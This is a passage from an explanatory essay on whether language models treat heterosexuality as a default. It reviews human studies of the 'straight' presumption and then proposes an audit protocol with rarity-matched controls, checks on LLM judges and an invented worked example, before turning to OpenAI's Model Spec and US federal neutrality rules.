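The bias that remained after accounting for the base rate also doesn't look much like disapproval. In the later studies, Lick and Johnson found that people judged a wider range of masculine and feminine cues as straight than as gay. After participants had looked at exaggerated faces, such as those of very masculine men, they accepted a wider range of cues as gay, and the bias shrank. Presumably an ordinary man looks less masculine after a series of very masculine ones. If the bias came from a belief about how people ought to live, a few minutes of looking at faces probably wouldn't have reduced it.

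Alt and colleagues propose a different cause. They think people avoid "gay" partly because they don't want to attach a stigmatising label to a stranger who may not be gay. Suppose someone feels that wrongly calling a person gay is three times as bad as wrongly calling them straight. They will do best to answer "gay" only when the probability exceeds this threshold:

cost of a wrong "gay" / (cost of a wrong "gay" + cost of a wrong "straight") = 3 / (3 + 1) = 75%

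On this account, a considerate person demands extra evidence because other people look down on being gay. This would be a normative default in the strict sense, even if the person judging had no prejudice.

Viera, Rydell and Hugenberg (2026) tested that explanation against base rates. They invented groups so that they could independently vary how common and how stigmatised each group was, then asked people to sort strangers into the groups by appearance. Base rates consistently affected the answers, while stigma did not. The researchers found the same pattern with a group that is stigmatised in real life.

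Their design is better suited to separating frequency from stigma than one that uses only gay and straight people, because gay people are both the rarer group and the stigmatised one. An invented stigma probably affects people less than one they grew up with, but the study of a real group partly addresses this problem. That study and the face experiments together suggest that people presume strangers to be straight mostly because of what they are used to seeing. The word "gaydar" may also reflect this. As In-Mind's *Straight talk about gaydar* points out, nobody calls it "straightdar", since people categorise others as straight first and only then look for signs that they are gay.

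### Surprise while reading

Readers might also reveal a default by slowing down or reacting when a sentence such as "he kissed his husband" contradicts their expectations. The closest evidence concerns women's and men's jobs. In *Strategic Processing of Gender Stereotypes in Sentence Comprehension*, Du and Zhang (2023) recorded brain activity while people read sentences such as "Li's daughter was a nurse" and "Li's son was a nurse". They measured the N400, an electrical response about 400 milliseconds after a word that tends to be larger when the word is harder to fit into its context.

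In one session, 80% of the sentences matched the stereotype, and in the other, half did. The N400 was larger for sentences that broke the stereotype, but only among readers who had the 80% session first.

The order in which people encountered the sentences changed how they responded to a male nurse. A larger N400 after "he kissed his husband" would show that readers hadn't expected "husband", but that could be because the word is less frequent in that context. The finding would be more interesting if the larger N400 persisted after many stories in which half the men had husbands, while equally rare details no longer caused one.

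### What models could have learned from people

The wedding stories suggest that some models default to heterosexual couples more often than human writers do. When Rios-Sialer started Claude's answer with the nurse at the altar, 3.3% of the stories had a same-sex couple, compared with 12% of the couples in stories people wrote unaided. At Claude's rate, only about one in 680 sets of 66 stories would contain eight or more same-sex couples. But the prompts differ. People may find a same-sex wedding easier to imagine for someone called Sherry than for a nurse, and the story about Sherry settles one partner's gender in advance. Giving current models the same opening words as the human writers would remove that problem.

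These participants also weren't the people who wrote Claude's training text. Eighty per cent were 40 or younger, and they wrote when same-sex marriage was legal in many countries. Much of the text that models learn from is older and probably contains fewer same-sex couples.

The habits in the telephone calls are easier for a model to pick up, at least if people write as they speak. Someone posting about a broken boiler might mention "my husband" in passing, and a woman might mention her wife in the same way. If writers say "a gay couple" but almost never "a heterosexual couple", a model that predicts the next word well will reproduce that asymmetry without adding to it.

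But many models don't seem to have learned how casually gay people mention their partners. One reason may be that researchers prompt them with the word "queer" or "gay", whereas the woman with the gammon said only "we". A model can learn from text like hers how people talk about dinner, but little in the text links dinner with lesbians.

Judgements of faces and voices are harder to apply to models, because someone who silently presumes that a stranger is straight produces no text for a model to learn from. The human results show that a bias toward "straight" can arise without disapproval, so we shouldn't infer disapproval from the same bias in a model. We can't tell from these results whether Llama 2 misses more romances between two women than people do. Finding out would require human readers to judge the same film dialogue with the same names.

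People and models also influence each other, because some of what people write with a model's help will end up in later training text. Baumler and Daumé worry that this loop could make an unbiased model more biased over time. Their wedding results allow a rough calculation. Suppose that each new model suggests a wife for Sherry as often as people gave her one when writing with the previous model. A straight line between their results for straight and queer suggestions gives:

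next share = 0.098 + 0.258 × current share

Whatever share the first model starts with, the share of stories that give Sherry a wife settles at about 13%, close to the 14% that people wrote unaided. For Joe, the share of stories with a same-sex spouse settles at about 9%, compared with 7% unaided. Over-concentration could stop a model from ever suggesting a wife for Sherry, but based on these figures, about one story in ten would still include one because some writers would add her themselves. Writers can't make that correction when a model writes the whole story.

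## How to build a measure that separates frequency from norm

Some American health systems have used software to choose patients for extra care. It was supposed to find the patients with the greatest needs, but it predicted the cost of their care instead, on the assumption that the two go together. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) point out in *Measurement and Fairness* that cost also depends on access to care, so Black and white patients with similar needs had very different costs. Only 18% of the patients one such model selected were Black.

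The share of heterosexual couples in a model's stories is a flawed measure of a norm because it also depends on how common such couples are.

The protocol below is meant to separate frequency from norm, but nobody has yet tested it as a whole. Its open prompts, swapped pairs and comparison of pretrained with fine-tuned models come from existing studies. The new parts are the working definition, the controls matched for rarity, and the use of equally unlikely couples to test how a model responds to evidence.

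### Define the concept before the metric

*Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) borrows a four-level framework from the social sciences. Researchers start with a broad concept, narrow it to an explicit definition, build instruments such as classifiers or instructions for human labellers, and only then produce numbers. Wallach and colleagues think AI evaluators often skip the definition. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used stereotype benchmarks, left crowdworkers to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype. "Women marry men" is such a generalisation, so a heteronormativity benchmark without an explicit definition would leave its labellers to settle the frequency objection themselves.

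Warner and Berlant's concept of heteronormativity covers everything from zoning laws to the plaque on Pioneer 10, so a working definition has to be much narrower. In the definition used here, a model treats heterosexuality as a normative default to the extent that it requires more of same-sex couples (a label, a reason or stronger evidence) than of other couples who are just as rare.

This definition leaves out institutions and every relationship outside the couple. Someone who thinks it harmful for same-sex couples to be rare in stories, whatever the cause, will also reject it. Jacobs and Wallach would call that a disagreement about values and would want people to debate it openly before the mathematics obscures it. An explicit definition also lets people who don't write code take part. In an example from Wallach and colleagues, disabled people might notice that a list of demeaning phrases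 omits calling them "inspirational". Gay readers might similarly want such a list to include praise for "resilience" in a letter of recommendation that mentions no hardship.

The five signs then need a measure and a control each:

| Sign | What to record | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Presumption | How often the model supplies a different-sex partner, and how much evidence makes it drop the guess | Other guesses that were equally likely |
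| Asymmetric labels | How often the text names a character's orientation, for gay and for straight characters | The same stories in a setting where most couples are same-sex |
| Explanation | How often the text accounts for the couple's being together | Different-sex couples who are equally unusual |
| Override | How often the model changes a relationship that the text states | The same passage with a different-sex couple, and passages with equally rare wording |
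| General statements | How often advice for all couples fits only a bride and groom | Advice for all drivers or all cooks that fits only the right-handed |

Adding these into a single score, as Wallach and colleagues do when they count demeaning phrases, works less well for couples. A wrong guess that a user corrects in one line is a different kind of failure from a translation that gives a woman's wife to a man, and a total would let fewer failures of one kind offset more of the other.

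### Write varied prompts and keep the unstated couples

The wording of the prompt can affect the result more than the choice of model. Wang and colleagues asked for profiles that had to state a sexual orientation. When the prompt was neutral about ethnicity, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made 46% of the people homosexual, 54% bisexual and none heterosexual. When the prompt asked for baby boomers, it made all of them heterosexual. Either prompt alone would have given a very misleading picture of the model.

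An audit should use many situations, including some where the couple is incidental, such as a mortgage application, a hospital visit, or an arithmetic problem about two people splitting a bill. Running 200 prompts ten times each is better than running 20 prompts a hundred times each, because stories from the same prompt tend to resemble one another. The temperature should be 1, so that the sampling settings don't exaggerate a small leaning.

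Researchers should repeat the test about a week later. Jacobs and Wallach describe a New York teacher with 26 years' experience whom a statistical model scored at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching presumably hadn't changed much, so the score was measuring something other than his teaching. If the share of same-sex couples in a chatbot's text jumps within a week, the developer may have changed the model, so researchers should record the exact version and date of each test.

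Some stories never state the partners' genders, as in "Alex and Sam signed the lease." These stories should have their own category rather than be counted as heterosexual or same-sex. Couples that include a non-binary person also need their own category. Names are harder to classify, so the researchers should decide in advance whether "Daniel" without a pronoun counts as a man, and ideally report the results both ways.

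### Check the judge against people

Most researchers would use a language model to label the stories, but that model may share the presumption the audit is meant to detect. If a story doesn't give Alex's and Sam's genders, for example, the model might still record a man and a woman. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on using language models as judges, distinguishes random measurement errors from systematic ones. A shared presumption is systematic, so it won't average out over more stories.

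Even careless mistakes are a problem when the thing being counted is rare:

reported share = true share × hit rate + (1 − true share) × false-alarm rate

Suppose that 0.6% of the couples are same-sex, and that the judge recognises 80% of them but wrongly labels 0.5% of the others as same-sex. The judge is right more than 99% of the time, but it will report a share of about 1%, and about half of the couples it labels as same-sex will not be.

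Agreement between two judges is only weak reassurance, because both may share the same error. Jacobs and Wallach make this point about COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its scores would probably agree with those of other tools that also treat arrests as a stand-in for crimes, but all of them miss crimes that led to no arrest. Two language models used as judges would likewise agree if they had learned the same presumption from similar text.

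People have to check the judge's labels, and a small random sample isn't enough. If they check 300 stories that the judge labeled heterosexual and find no mistakes, it could still be wrong about 1% of such stories, and that may be as many stories as it labeled same-sex. They should check every story labeled same-sex, and test the judge separately on a set with plenty of same-sex and unstated couples. If the stories are short, it may be simpler for people to label them all, since reading 2,000 stories at 20 seconds each takes about 11 hours.

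Human labellers also presume partners' genders. One remedy is to make them underline the words that establish each partner's gender. If they find nothing to underline, they label the couple "unstated".

### Match the controls for rarity

Over-concentration makes any rare option rarer, so the audit needs to include rare options that nobody minds. Twins are a good choice because a writer describing a birth has to specify whether one baby arrives or two, and few people think that twins need justifying. Left-handedness is a poor choice because a writer can leave out which hand a character uses, whereas most love stories need pronouns, which usually reveal the couple's genders. If twins account for 3% of births in a model's training text and same-sex couples for 3% of its couples, over-concentration alone should shrink both shares in the model's output by roughly the same amount.

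Twins may be an unusual case because novelists are fond of them, so a dozen such traits would be safer than one. Each should be a choice with a single dominant option, because over-concentration works differently when several options are about equally common. The comparison also requires counting both things in the training text, which is possible only for open models such as OLMo-2. For closed models, researchers have to use a stand-in, such as a large collection of recent fiction, which weakens the conclusion.

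The next control varies the strength of the evidence. Researchers write a scene about two women in steps: they share a flat, one invites the other to dinner, they kiss, they celebrate an anniversary, one calls the other her wife. After each step, the researchers ask the model how the two are related. The model may reasonably start with a higher probability of romance for a man and a woman in the same scene, so a fairer comparison is a man and a woman who are as unlikely to be lovers as the two women, such as a bus driver and a passenger. If the model starts at 4% for both pairs, evidence that is 24 times as likely between lovers as between other people should bring both to 50%. If the model labels the driver and the passenger a couple at the kiss, but labels the two women "close friends" until the word "wife", rarity doesn't explain the difference.

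Readers should first rate how much each step reveals about each pair, because sharing a flat is weaker evidence of romance between two women than between a man and a woman. The test should also continue for several turns after the last step to check whether a correction lasts, since a chatbot may apologise for saying "husband" and then say it again ten messages later.

Researchers can measure explanation with swapped pairs, giving the model the same request about two women, about a man and a woman, and about a man and a woman who are unusual in some harmless way, such as having had the same surname before they met. Labellers then mark any passage that accounts for the couple being together, such as one about a father who has come to accept the relationship. Suppose they find such a passage in 30% of the stories about two women, 12% of those about the couple with one surname and 5% of those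 about the ordinary couple. Being unusual would then account for 7 points of the 25-point gap between the two women and the ordinary couple, and the other 18 would need a different explanation. To address Cohen's objection, the researchers should repeat this with couples who differ in race, income and marital status.

Finally, the audit should compare a model before and after fine-tuning, where the developer has released both versions. A pretrained model doesn't follow instructions reliably, so both versions should continue the same opening lines. If twins and same-sex couples both become rarer after fine-tuning, the cause is probably over-concentration. If only same-sex couples become rarer, fine-tuning has changed how the model writes about couples in particular.

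### An invented audit

Suppose that researchers run 20 open prompts a hundred times each on a chatbot, and people label all 2,000 stories. In 300 of them at least one partner's gender is unstated. The remaining 1,700 contain 17 same-sex couples, or 1.0%. Wilson's formula, which behaves well for small shares, gives a 95% interval:

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.01, n = 1,700 and z = 1.96, the interval runs from 0.6% to 1.6%. This is a little too narrow because the formula treats the stories as independent. If stories from the same prompt are even slightly alike (a correlation of 0.02), the 1,700 stories give only as much information as about 630 independent ones, and the interval widens to 0.5% to 2.1%.

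This result supports the claim that the chatbot writes fewer same-sex couples for these prompts than a 3% base rate would produce, but not the claim that it follows a norm. If twins and the other control traits also fall from 3% to about 1%, over-concentration is enough to explain the result. If they stay near 3%, something specific to couples is keeping the number down, though the cause could still be that the training text contains few same-sex couples.

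A judge that presumed heterosexuality would have counted the 300 unstated couples as heterosexual and reported a heterosexual couple in 99% of all the stories, when the text establishes one in only 84%.

The researchers then give the chatbot 200 passages that state a same-sex relationship and ask for a summary of each. They do the same with 200 copies in which the only change is that the couple is a man and a woman. The chatbot changes the relationship in 12 of the same-sex passages and 2 of the others:

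| Passages | Overrides | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-sex couple | 12 of 200 | 6% | 3.5% to 10.2% |
| Different-sex couple | 2 of 200 | 1% | 0.3% to 3.6% |

The difference is 5 percentage points, with an interval from about 1.4 to 9.3. If no passage went wrong in both versions and each error was equally likely to fall in either version, the 14 errors would split 12 to 2 or more unevenly only about 1.3% of the time.

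These 14 errors are better evidence of a norm than the 1,700 stories are, because the chatbot misreports same-sex couples more often than different-sex ones even though every passage states the relationship. "Six times as often" would be too precise, since the lower figure rests on two errors. The 6% figure applies only to these passages, not to the text users paste in.

It would help to add a set of passages whose wording is equally rare but has nothing to do with couples. If the chatbot garbles 11 of 200 of those, it is probably just bad at unusual text. If it garbles only 2, the problem is specific to same-sex couples, and a norm becomes the most plausible explanation.

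One result can also change without the other. A developer could quickly raise the first figure to 3% by adding an instruction to include more same-sex couples, but the chatbot might still change "wife" to "friend".

### What should a model do instead?

An audit describes what a model does, and people who agree about the result may still disagree about the remedy.

One view is that stories should match the population. This is the natural target for simulated people, such as invented respondents used to test a survey. It is less satisfying for fiction, because if 3% of couples were same-sex, someone who read ten stories, each about one couple, would have a 74% chance of encountering no same-sex couple. It is also hard to do, because a chatbot can't keep count across millions of separate conversations and would have to choose at random each time, which models do badly. A developer could instead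 have ordinary software choose the couple at random and pass the result to the model, but would still have to decide which population to match.

Leaving gender open works well in advice, where "you and your partner" fits everyone. It is awkward in a long love story and sometimes close to impossible in Spanish or French. Readers may also assume that an unspecified couple is a man and a woman, as Warner expected viewers of the plaque to do. If a model never stated anyone's gender, its text would contain no visible same-sex couples.

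The response could also be a question about the partner's gender. Suppose that 3% of the users who mention a wedding are marrying someone of their own gender. Asking then reduces total inconvenience only if a wrong guess is more than about 33 times as bad as being asked (1 / 0.03). That may well be true for a speech that someone will read aloud, but it is unlikely for a seating plan. The total doesn't show how the inconvenience is distributed, though. Without the question, the wrong guesses affect the same few people every time, whereas asking spreads a small nuisance over everyone.

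Others would have the model deliberately vary its answers more than population figures would justify. Fiction is the best place for this, because nobody expects love stories to match population statistics, and a chatbot can offer three different premises and let the user choose. Some users will find the variation arbitrary or political. Warner's worry about characters included only to represent a group would also apply, and the problem might get worse if the model included them to meet a target.

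A model doesn't have to follow the same policy for every task. It seems sensible to match the population when simulating one, leave gender open in advice, ask about gender when it matters and the user is there to answer, and vary the couples in fiction. A translation or summary should keep the couple that is in the original text.

Any of the measures could also do harm if developers used it as a training target. Wallach and colleagues warn that a developer who suppresses demeaning text might censor advice that members of a group want about their own lives. Likewise, a model trained to avoid explaining same-sex couples might be unable to write a decent coming-out story for a teenager who asks for one.

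### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, implies a similar division by task. In one example, a user asks what questions to ask "my nurse" before a procedure. The model should answer "You should ask your nurse", and "You should ask her" counts as a violation. The example is about a nurse's gender, but the same reasoning applies to a bride's partner. In another example, a user wants help with a Valentine's card for "my husband". In the recommended reply, the model asks about the tone and any special memories, without needing to know whether the user is a man or a woman.

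OpenAI tells the model to weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question when deciding whether to ask. Someone who asks about colleges in Rochester should get an answer about Rochester, New York, with a note that the model can switch if they meant another Rochester. A model helping to plan a wedding could likewise say that it has assumed a bride and groom. However, two brides would learn from that note that they are being treated as the exception, and they might mind, while someone from Rochester, Minnesota, probably wouldn't.

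Override is the easiest case, because a model that translates or reformats a text should not change anything the user didn't ask it to change. OpenAI illustrates fairness with a swapped pair, in which the same proof of Pythagoras's theorem must get the same mark whether the student is called Mike or Maria.

Models may fall short of these intentions. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the guidelines partly as a target, usually up to three months ahead of what the models do. It also describes a default as the model's "best guess" when nobody has stated a preference. That guess is about what this user wants, which may differ from the base rate among couples. The changes listed for August 2026 in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) mainly concern teenagers, false premises and how models describe their own abilities.

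### Federal rules on ideological neutrality

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on the language models that US federal agencies buy, which the Federal Register published as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It requires models to be truthful when users want facts, and to be ideologically neutral. Its objections include the "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs", and one of its examples is an image model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings.

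The order doesn't mention sexual orientation or define "sexual representation", so its bearing on couples is uncertain. A developer who deliberately raised the share of same-sex couples to one in ten might violate it. So might one who deliberately removed them, since the order forbids developers to intentionally encode "partisan or ideological judgments" unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. That rule is much harder to apply to a default that a model picked up from its training text without anyone intending it. The truthfulness requirement covers requests for facts or analysis, so it probably doesn't apply to a love story, but a summary that calls a woman's wife her friend would be inaccurate on any reading.

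The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) provided the detailed guidance in December 2025. It covers only what agencies buy, not what companies offer the public, and it lapses after two years unless the office's director decides otherwise. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the Department of Energy informed its staff of the new requirements in *Unbiased AI Principles* (2026).

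Agencies that want more than the basic paperwork may ask a vendor for the results of its bias tests. The Office of Management and Budget suggests tests with pairs of prompts on political topics, and scores that compare a model's answers to ambiguous and straightforward questions. Both designs would also work for prompts about couples, which the suggestions don't mention. For example, "My cousin is getting married" is ambiguous, so an answer that mentions a groom adds an assumption. If the prompt is "My cousin is marrying her girlfriend", which is straightforward, an answer that mentions a groom contradicts what the user wrote.
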